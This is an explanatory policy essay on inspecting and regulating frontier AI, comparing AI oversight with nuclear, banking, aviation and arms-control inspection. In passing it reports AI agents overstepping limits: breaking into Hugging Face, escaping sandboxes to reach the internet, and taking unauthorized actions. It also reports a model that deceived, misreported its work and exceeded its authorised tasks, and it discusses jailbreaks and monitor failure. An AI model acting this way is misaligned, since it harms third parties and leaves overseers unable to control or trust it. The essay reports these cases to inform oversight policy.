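On 12 June, shortly after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), who was sending Fable 5 a greeting every minute, got a reply just before 6:58 that evening and an error message at 6:59.

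The order shows that a government can stop a commercial model within hours. It is much weaker evidence on whether inspection works, because the government seems to have acted on a report from Amazon researchers. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify software flaws and in one case to write code to exploit one. Anthropic objected that it had seen no evidence of a broad or universal jailbreak. An inspector with access to the model could have tested how broad the jailbreak was by trying it on many kinds of request.

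Export controls were also a poor fit, because they are meant to keep technology from foreigners and this order took the models away from Americans too. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security company, said Mythos didn't necessarily need restricting yet, although later models might. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that, two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

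### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July, the day it traced the attack to its own agents, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted a larger run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some small experiments. OpenAI said it had not paused all research, training or products.

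The pause led OpenAI to improve how it handles alarms. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitors alert staff when an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, at least on paper. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so a company under pressure to cut costs has a reason to weaken the monitoring.

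In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training again, and this time it had teams of agents try to break out of their own sandboxes. The agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI repaired these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The company did not need outside approval of the repairs before resuming. It announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

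### A shelved version and a restricted one

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test result stopping a release. OpenAI's internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The company gave up an October launch just before its developer conference.

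But OpenAI shelved only that version, and by November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Checkpoints from between the two versions would help an inspector see whether OpenAI had trained away the deception or only its visible signs.

OpenAI restricted some features of the original GPT-6 Astra instead of the whole model. It gave a small group of testers the most advanced hacking abilities and planned to admit more defenders later. Everyone else got a version that should refuse such work, so the restriction works only while the safeguards hold. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts aimed at forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At a 91.5% refusal rate, at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed about 83% of the time (1 − 0.915<sup>20</sup>). The true chance should be lower, because real attempts resemble one another and OpenAI also monitors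 accounts and runs separate filters.

OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### Anthropic's halted tests

After disclosing its three break-ins on 30 July, Anthropic halted outside hacking tests of unreleased models for several weeks, and its own tests more briefly, according to Reuters. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that it also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August. Some environments were still waiting for manual review or a better monitor, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

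Stopping the tests made sense, since badly configured tests had caused the break-ins. But it also kept outsiders from examining the hacking abilities of unreleased models for several weeks. A rule that makes companies halt dangerous tests should therefore include a safe way for inspectors to continue their work, perhaps in an environment with no physical connection to the internet.

### What has happened since October

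On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Anthropic is using the time to protect its weights and improve alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (UNN, 2026) reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems and postponed full internal use of one frontier model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) adds that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models.

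Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. It can use the model for safety and security research immediately. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check any of this, because Anthropic supplied both the original date and the new one, and decides for itself which research counts as safety work. It also cites the best evidence that the delay is real. In its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus can have legal consequences. METR's team inside Anthropic might also be able to see when a large training run starts. METR could then tell the public if Anthropic broke its promise, but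 could not stop the run.

The critic has a stronger case about how much Anthropic gave up. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so the products it was selling came out before the announcement. However, Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead through its earlier decision to hold back Mythos from February to June.

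### How company thresholds are meant to work

Companies have tried to settle in advance which findings should lead to restrictions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, defines levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards that each level requires. A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems
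- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

On 7 August OpenAI said that Astra might meet this definition. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company had "voluntarily informed" the White House that it would delay the release. Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser, and it combined previously unknown flaws into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI designated the model Critical on 1 September and released it within days, after concluding that the new safeguards were good enough. The top threshold caused a delay and limits on some features. OpenAI designed the threshold to require safeguards, and it leads to a lasting ban only if the company can't build them.

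OpenAI decided both that Astra had crossed the threshold and that its safeguards were adequate. An outsider could repeat the browser test fairly easily, but whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk is more a matter of opinion, and OpenAI loses money if it decides they don't.

Thresholds based on ability also miss some dangers. OpenAI had not designated either model that attacked Hugging Face as Critical, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company plans to rewrite the framework so that it covers training as well as release.

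Anthropic had committed, under its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outpaced its safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops and the others don't, the most advanced models will come from less careful companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a company can do more to move its rivals towards safer practices when it is in the lead. But the new condition makes the promise harder to check. An evaluator at Anthropic may find that a model is dangerous and its safeguards are weak, and still not know whether the company should pause,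 because that depends on unreleased models at other companies.

The companies' actions have not closely matched their pledges. In August, while OpenAI was pausing, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In November, Anthropic delayed training anyway. Governments therefore can't learn much about when a company will pause from its written policy.

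Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei now proposes laws giving public authorities the final decision on training, internal use and release. Officials could block any of these if a model posed an unacceptable risk or fell short of the safety standard for its level of ability. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI should become relative to people.

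### Putting the burden on the developer

A law could go further and require a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer could not proceed until a regulator accepted it. *Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper, describes four main arguments: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the system would behave well even though it could do harm, or trustworthy AI advisers consider the system safe.

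Requiring an approved safety case before release would change what happens when the evidence is unclear. Apollo's tests of Astra, for example, were inconclusive, and OpenAI was free to release the model anyway. Under such a requirement, OpenAI would have had to find better evidence or rely on a different argument, such as the strength of its monitors.

An inspector would then have a specific argument to test. Suppose a developer claims its model won't help strangers break into well-defended systems, because the model refuses such requests, a monitor catches any it doesn't refuse, and staff then step in. The inspector would first check that the argument covers the version on sale, with the tools customers can use, and then try new jailbreaks instead of repeating the developer's tests.

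The inspector would also have to check how the safeguards fail together. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the shares of attacks that the refusals, the monitor and the staff would each fail to stop. If the failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

*abc*.

With Astra's refusal result, *a* is 0.085. With invented values of 0.1 for *b* and 0.2 for *c*, 0.17% of attacks get through if the safeguards fail independently. But a jailbreak that makes a request look innocent may fool the model, the monitor and the staff. In the worst case, every attack that defeats the refusals also defeats the other two safeguards, and 8.5% get through, 50 times as many. A developer who has measured each safeguard separately can't tell which figure is closer to the truth. To find out, the inspector has to send the same attacks through the whole system.

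Approval, like an audit finding, should lapse when its conditions change, for example when the developer switches off a monitor that the argument for approval relies on.

No law required Anthropic to act when METR criticised one of its risk reports in May. These reports already resemble safety cases, and under a safety-case rule, a regulator could have withheld permission until Anthropic supplied better evidence.

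The main danger of such a rule is how much it leaves to the regulator. Developers have the staff to write long, persuasive documents, and an overworked official may approve them after checking only that every section is there. A very strict official could block every model, since nobody can prove that a capable system has no dangerous behaviour. The law would therefore have to state how much risk is acceptable, and legislators may be reluctant to set a number.

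### Open-weight models

Outsiders don't need the developer's permission to inspect an open-weight model. They can retrain it to bring out hidden abilities, test it for as long as they can pay for the computing, and publish whatever they find. This gives them better access to the model itself than any evaluator has at OpenAI.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because customers used it through servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. The developer of an open-weight model can delete the file from its website, but other people will keep their copies. They can also train the model to stop refusing requests, and no company will be monitoring what they do on their own machines. A court could forbid businesses to offer the model, but that would deter large companies more than criminals.

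A restriction on releasing a model's weights has to come before the developer publishes them. Until then the weights are secret, and outsiders need the developer's consent or a legal right to inspect them. Publishing the weights gives outsiders excellent access, which can help people prepare for what the model can do but comes too late to prevent the release.

Open-weight models also limit how long it is useful to restrict closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. That estimate is now more than a year old. It measures general ability, so open models may be further behind in a specialised skill such as hacking. It also measures the lag between public releases, and companies often have stronger unreleased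 models.

Suppose that open-weight models gain a dangerous ability *L* months after a closed model does, and that the closed model's developer takes *d* months to find the problem and restrict access. However long the restriction lasts, it can keep the ability from the public for at most

*L* − *d*

months. With a lag of three months and one month to detect the problem, that leaves two. Anthropic's 19-day suspension of Fable 5 would fit within that time. A four-month hold like the one on Mythos might outlast it, unless Mythos was further ahead than the average closed model. Faster inspection would help, because each week saved on detection adds a week in which the restriction works.

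A training pause lets rivals catch up. A company with a three-month lead loses half of it by pausing for six weeks while everyone else continues at the same speed. American law alone can't prevent this, because Chinese companies build many of the strongest open-weight models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, believes that making the risks very small will take many years of slower development. He notes that the US lead over China is nowhere near that long, and wants the United States to pause now and use the time to seek an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

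A short restriction can still help if defenders use the time well. OpenAI's plan to give defenders early access to Astra's hacking abilities depends on their repairing software before attackers get a similar model, but repairs can be slow. For example, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's programmers had corrected the underlying mistake in their source code in February, but they didn't know it was a security hole and released no new version until OpenAI told them in the autumn. After programmers publish a repair, everyone who uses the software still has to install it, and with a lag of three months many of them may not finish in time.

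## What inspection achieved in other industries and between states

Inspectors of nuclear plants, banks, aircraft makers and foreign weapons programmes have had powers that AI evaluators are only now asking for. Their record shows what those powers can achieve and under what conditions.

### Nuclear plants and banks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at power plants in 1978 and extended the practice to every site after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Charnock and colleagues cite the federal rule on these inspectors' access as a precedent for embedded assessments. The rule requires the operator to give resident inspectors an office and "immediate unfettered access" equal to that of regular employees, and forbids staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. This access is close to what Altman promised evaluators, except that a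 plant operator can't bargain over it. Operators pay for most of the NRC's work through compulsory fees, but they don't choose their inspectors. The NRC normally moves an inspector to another site after seven years at most.

NRC inspectors also have precise standards to apply. For example, a plant's licence states how much cooling water may leak from an unidentified source, typically one gallon a minute. If the operator can't bring a larger leak under the limit in time, it has to shut the reactor down. AI developers don't have to meet any comparable numerical limit.

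Even so, resident inspectors can miss a serious danger. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining was holding back the high-pressure water. The damage had developed over years, and NRC inspectors had worked at the plant throughout. The NRC had drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of 2001 so that the operator could look for cracks, but then let the plant run until February 2002. The agency's inspector general found that the NRC had delayed the shutdown largely to save the operator money. The operator later accepted that some employees had given the NRC false information.

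American bank examiners may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They often find problems and then fail to get them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved warnings against it. The Federal Reserve's review found that they had underestimated the danger as the bank tripled in size, and had been too slow to make it fix known faults. When the run came, customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a single day. An AI inspectorate that took months to follow up a warning would likewise be too slow to deal with an agent that escapes over a weekend.

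A Senate investigation found that examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies in five years at Washington Mutual, a savings bank that failed in 2008, but that the regulator had not forced the bank to correct them. The regulator depended on the bank's fees for 12% to 15% of its revenue, and banks could switch regulators by changing their type of charter. Nuclear plant operators also pay fees to their regulator, but they cannot switch to another one. An AI developer that could choose its assessor from a list would be closer to Washington Mutual's position.

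*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin 2026), a working paper from the Hoover Institution think tank at Stanford University, argues that bank supervision works because banks need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, so they can't ignore their supervisors. An AI company could move abroad or publish its models. The threat to leave is weaker if the company depends on enormous data centres and on customers in the country it would leave, but no AI company currently needs a charter to operate.

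### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets selected employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, but the manufacturer pays them. In a 2016 survey of these employees at Boeing, which a congressional committee later published, 39% reported potential undue pressure.

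Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Late in development, Boeing made the software more powerful and extended it to low speeds. Key FAA officials who had looked at the earlier version did not learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

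Some delegation is hard to avoid in AI, where the companies also have most of the expertise. The FAA's particular mistake was to rely on Boeing to say when an earlier assessment no longer applied. An AI evaluator who relies on the developer to report changes in a model's tools or monitors runs the same risk, and those tools and monitors change far more often than an aircraft does.

The FAA did have strong powers to keep a plane from flying. An airliner can't legally carry passengers without the FAA's approval, and after the second crash the agency kept the 737 MAX grounded for 20 months. It grounded the plane two days after China's regulator did, so having more than one regulator helped.

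### The United Nations in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq with open-ended powers that few other inspectors have had. Before the war, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had regularly visited the nuclear sites that Iraq declared, but it missed a secret effort to make material for a bomb. Part of that effort took place in other buildings at a complex the inspectors were visiting.

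In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. It created a special commission, UNSCOM, to check that Iraq did so, alongside the IAEA. Inspectors gained the right to immediate, unrestricted access to any site, record or vehicle, and Iraq could not freely export oil until it complied.

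Iraq resisted from the start. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots while trucks drove off with equipment for enriching uranium, but the inspectors had already photographed the load. In September Iraqi forces held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it refused to give back documents about the nuclear programme, but the team kept them. By 1998 UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents.

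UNSCOM's inspectors exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme largely by tracing its purchases. Iraq denied until 1995 that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors found that it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, which was far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq could not explain where some 17 tonnes had gone, and in July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents. In August Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with them, and handed over hundreds of thousands of pages of documents. An inspector who compares an AI company's chips with its declared training runs would be using the same method, and might also need an insider to explain any gap.

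Inspectors lost access because the Security Council no longer agreed on sanctions. Russia, France and China came to favour easing them, so Iraq had less to lose by refusing inspections. It closed "presidential sites" to inspectors and ended cooperation in October 1998. The inspectors left in December, just before American and British bombing. Weeks later, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq's leaders, as Iraq had long claimed. UNSCOM had relied on experts lent by governments, which gave it skilled staff but made the accusation easy to believe.

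UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months. They found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, but they could not certify that there were none. They knew Iraq had once had such weapons, but they couldn't establish what had happened to them because Iraq had secretly destroyed many in 1991 without keeping adequate records. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. An American-led search later concluded that the stockpiles had been gone for years.

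Inspection worked much better in South Africa, with less coercion. The country built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and in 1993 invited the IAEA to inspect any site within reason. It also supplied years of production records, which inspectors could compare with the uranium that remained. The IAEA found nothing to suggest that any was missing. An AI developer that quietly deletes a dangerous model and its logs could end up in Iraq's position, unable to prove a true claim that the model is gone.

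### Nuclear inspections after Iraq

In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to correct the weakness that Iraq had exposed, which was that inspectors were mostly limited to agreed points at declared sites. Under the protocol, states must also declare such things as uranium mines, fuel research and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit further locations at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if already at the site, and can take dust samples that reveal past work with uranium or plutonium.

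More than 140 states have brought an additional protocol with the IAEA into force, but doing so is voluntary and some states have changed their minds. Iran applied its protocol from 2016 until February 2021, then stopped, and the IAEA could no longer monitor much of Iran's nuclear programme.

The IAEA also knows roughly how large a loss of material it needs to detect. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough to make a bomb and plans its inspections to detect a loss of that size in time. Computing power is the nearest equivalent in AI, but nobody knows how much it takes to train a dangerous model, and the amount falls as training methods improve.

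### Chemical and biological weapons

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member state can demand an inspection of any place in another member state. The accused government can't refuse, and the treaty's executive council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The accused government may protect secrets by covering equipment, locking away papers or logging off computers, but it must then make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in some other way.

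No government has ever used this power to demand an inspection. One that did would risk embarrassment if inspectors found nothing, might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and could expect a demand in return. Routine inspections, which involve no accusation, have been far more useful. Through them, the treaty's inspectors had verified by July 2023 the destruction of all the stockpiles that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. They had less success with undeclared weapons, as in Syria, which joined in 2013 with an incomplete declaration. An AI treaty that allowed inspections only after an accusation might lead to just as few.

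The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Negotiators spent more than six years on an agreement that would have added declarations, routine visits and investigations, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose defence research and the trade secrets of drug companies, which had lobbied against the visits. The concern about catching cheats was serious, since the fermenters that make vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a small culture is enough to start a large batch.

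AI has features of both nuclear and biological weapons. Training a frontier model takes a huge industrial site that uses a lot of electricity, rather like enriching uranium. The finished weights are more like a bacterial culture, since anyone who has a copy can hide it and make more. Rival governments would therefore find it easiest to verify limits on training, before there are weights to copy.

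### What rivals could verify about AI

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mainly from the research organisation RAND, set out how a government could prove that it was following agreed rules. They consider only large-scale work, which they define as work that uses thousands of advanced chips over several months. The government would have to show four things:

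- its declared models and their outputs came from the training and computation it described
- those models passed the required tests
- known data centres did no undeclared work
- it had no hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips large enough to break the rules.

Inspectors could check a declared training run much as they could check fine-tuning, by rerunning a random sample of the work, but they would do so on a computer both sides trust. They would then use instruments in the data centre to determine whether the chips had done any undeclared work.

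If a data centre had 100,000 chips and power meters could estimate their total work to within 5%, the operator could still hide the work of 5,000 chips, which is enough to meet Baker and colleagues' definition of large-scale. For this reason, they think inspectors would need several independent methods, and they describe six.

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips run only approved software and keep traces of their work for confidential analysis | Some features are common; designs that rivals would trust are not, and old chips may need replacing |
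| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Some versions could fit existing chips; the analysis is an unsolved problem |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total work, and secure computers rerun samples | Needs suitable sensors, secure computers and ways to spot faked workloads |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
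| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Exists now; other countries can't easily check its findings |

A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest point. If *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>4</sub> are the chances of catching a violation of each of the four requirements, the whole scheme catches a well-informed cheat with probability

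min(*p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, *p*<sub>3</sub>, *p*<sub>4</sub>).

Suppose sensors, interviews and whistleblowers each have a 50% chance of revealing undeclared work in a known data centre. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one reveals it is 87.5%. But if a secret data centre has only a 20% chance of being found, a government that wants to hide work will build one, and the better checks at known sites won't help.

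Governments could begin with methods that rely on people, because a large project needs many staff and any of them might report a violation. If each of 100 people has a 3% chance of reporting one, the chance that at least one person does is about 95% (1 − 0.97<sup>100</sup>). With ten people, it is about 26%. This calculation assumes that they decide independently, which is doubtful in a state that watches its scientists and can punish their families. Fewer people will also know about a secret project as AI agents take over more of the research.

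Baker and colleagues, writing in July 2025, found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that states could get around the technical layers on and beside the chips until researchers make substantial progress. Many of the devices did not exist at the time or had not faced a serious attack. One difficulty is mutual distrust of hardware. A Chinese data centre would have to accept a device that might contain an American back door, and American inspectors would have to trust readings from a device in Chinese hands.

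Even a perfect scheme would have limits. An inspector could confirm that a country had kept every training run below an agreed size without knowing whether runs of that size were safe. Baker and colleagues also exclude most small-scale work from their scope, including small deployments of a frontier model, which might be enough for a serious cyberattack. Only chip features and network taps might cover such deployments.

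### Is politics the only obstacle?

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that the United States and China need not wait for any of these devices. Each could place human inspectors inside the other's AI companies. The inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question staff, and read code, messages, work logs and computing records, but not change anything. AI tools would search the records for suspicious activity. Inspectors could enforce quite detailed limits, for example by auditing the jobs that use the most computing power to see whether AI agents were designing their own successors.

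To find hidden projects, the United States and China would audit the few companies that make advanced chips, compare their output with the chips in declared data centres, and check satellite images and electricity use. According to AI Frontiers, the supply chain is concentrated enough that this should give a confident count. Even a 1% error could matter, since it would amount to 20,000 chips in a stock of two million. American sales records may also cover less of China's stock over time. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the most advanced Nvidia chips it could buy while it built its own supply chain, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China would therefore have to open its own chip factories to auditors too.

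AI Frontiers points out that American and Russian inspectors counted each other's nuclear warheads for more than two decades, which shows that enemies can accept intrusive visits. Under New START, the last treaty of this kind, the host could keep the warheads covered, so inspectors learned how many a missile carried without learning how to build a warhead. An inspector who reads an AI company's code, however, sees the design itself. Such arrangements can also lapse easily. New START inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

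The commentary replies that AI secrets leak anyway, through spies, hackers and staff who change jobs, so inspection would give away little. The companies don't act as though they believe this. Anthropic hides the architecture of its models even from METR, and OpenAI does not let its assessors read internal messages. Both would presumably object more strongly to inspectors from a rival state. The record of friendly inspections also suggests that hidden training would be harder to spot than a plane on a runway, to which the commentary compares it. Three researchers at OpenAI needed AI help, which was unreliable, to read the records of one three-day incident.

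Koonin takes nearly the opposite view. He accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but argues that "no jurisdiction can unilaterally constrain what capabilities exist". He gives three reasons. First, nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and radioactive traces, but a data centre that trains a language model looks much like one that forecasts the weather. Second, states keep agreements only if they lose little power by doing so. Third, a limit on AI development would deprive doctors, farmers and programmers of better tools, so voters would not support it for long.

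His argument is well supported for abilities behind the frontier, because the methods are public and people can already download capable open-weight models. But his example of an undetectable project, a model with 70 billion weights on rented computers, is far below the frontier. Baker and colleagues estimate that frontier development used close to hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025. A hundred thousand chips of that period, with their cooling, draw more than 100 megawatts, and a government would struggle to hide the power lines and the heat.

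But this advantage wears off. Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and about 1,200 in four, which is below the scale that Baker and colleagues think inspectors could monitor. Inspecting data centres could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by some years, but couldn't prevent it indefinitely.

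Koonin's argument about self-interest depends on how governments see the danger. If an AI disaster would hurt both countries whoever caused it, as AI Frontiers argues, each has a selfish reason to want the other inspected. But if leaders mainly expect AI to give one side military superiority, neither side will accept a limit that might make it lose its lead. His argument about benefits is stronger against a ban than against inspection, because a doctor can keep using a model while someone inspects the company that built it.

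A country's own inspections can also be worthwhile without global control. Agents built by an American company broke into Hugging Face, and an American law could have required better containment whatever China did. Koonin himself wants developers in the United States to keep detailed test and incident records that a government body can read. He favours narrow international agreements on matters such as AI-designed biological weapons and attacks on nuclear command systems. He also wants public money for interpretability research, because inspection will be easier if scientists can explain what models do.

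### Where the US-China dialogue stands

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but not yet about inspecting each other. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The talks did not cover export controls on chips. China's commerce ministry described the exchange as the countries' first dialogue on AI, held as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

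Later that month Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official statements side by side. They match almost word for word except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. The Greek outlet InfoCom noted that the White House announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would count, or what each side would have to disclose.

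The channel's usefulness will depend on those details. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably appoint technical staff to do it. He suggested that an agent breaking into computers in either country might be one trigger. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so even an honest government might send its alert too late.

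Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing good practice comes closest to inspection, and could help if it gave both countries comparable tests. But each country would still test its own models and decide what to report.

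Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed always to involve humans in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement from the meeting includes the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard because an outsider can't see whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or just pressed a button, and the computing involved could be far too small for the methods that Baker and colleagues describe.

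Rivalry continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Each country is also gathering partners. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* counts 26 signatories to an American-led declaration on AI supply chains and 37 members of a Chinese-led AI organisation founded in July. Both groups would have to accept an inspectorate, though some governments, such as Singapore's, cooperate with both sides.

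United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA. He still sees some value in the talks, because they may help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. American and Soviet leaders likewise took a smaller step first, setting up a hotline in 1963, 25 years before they accepted inspectors at missile bases. AI developers release new models every few months, so a wait that long would span many generations of models.

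### Conditions for success

The successful inspectors had a right of entry that the host could not easily withdraw, and something definite to count or measure. They or their backers could also withhold something the host needed, such as a licence or oil revenue. UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspectorate in Iraq, lost its effectiveness when the Security Council stopped backing it, although its legal powers had not changed.

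A legislature could create many of these conditions for developers on its own territory, much as Congress did for nuclear plants. It can't create a reliable measure of how dangerous a model is, because that depends on research. Rival states could count each other's chips for the next few years, but the political conditions for inspection between them are mostly missing.

| Condition | Evidence from other fields | AI within one country | AI between rival states |
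|---|---|---|---|
| The host can't refuse entry | NRC inspectors have had this right for decades; Iran withdrew wider access | Partly in the EU; voluntary in the United States | No |
| The host needs something from the inspectors or their backers | Airliners need certificates; Iraq wanted sanctions lifted | Rarely, since most developers need no licence | Weak; each side controls some supplies the other wants |
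| Inspectors can measure something definite | Plutonium, chemical stocks and leaks of cooling water | Computing power and security faults, but not overall danger | Chips and large data centres, for a few years |
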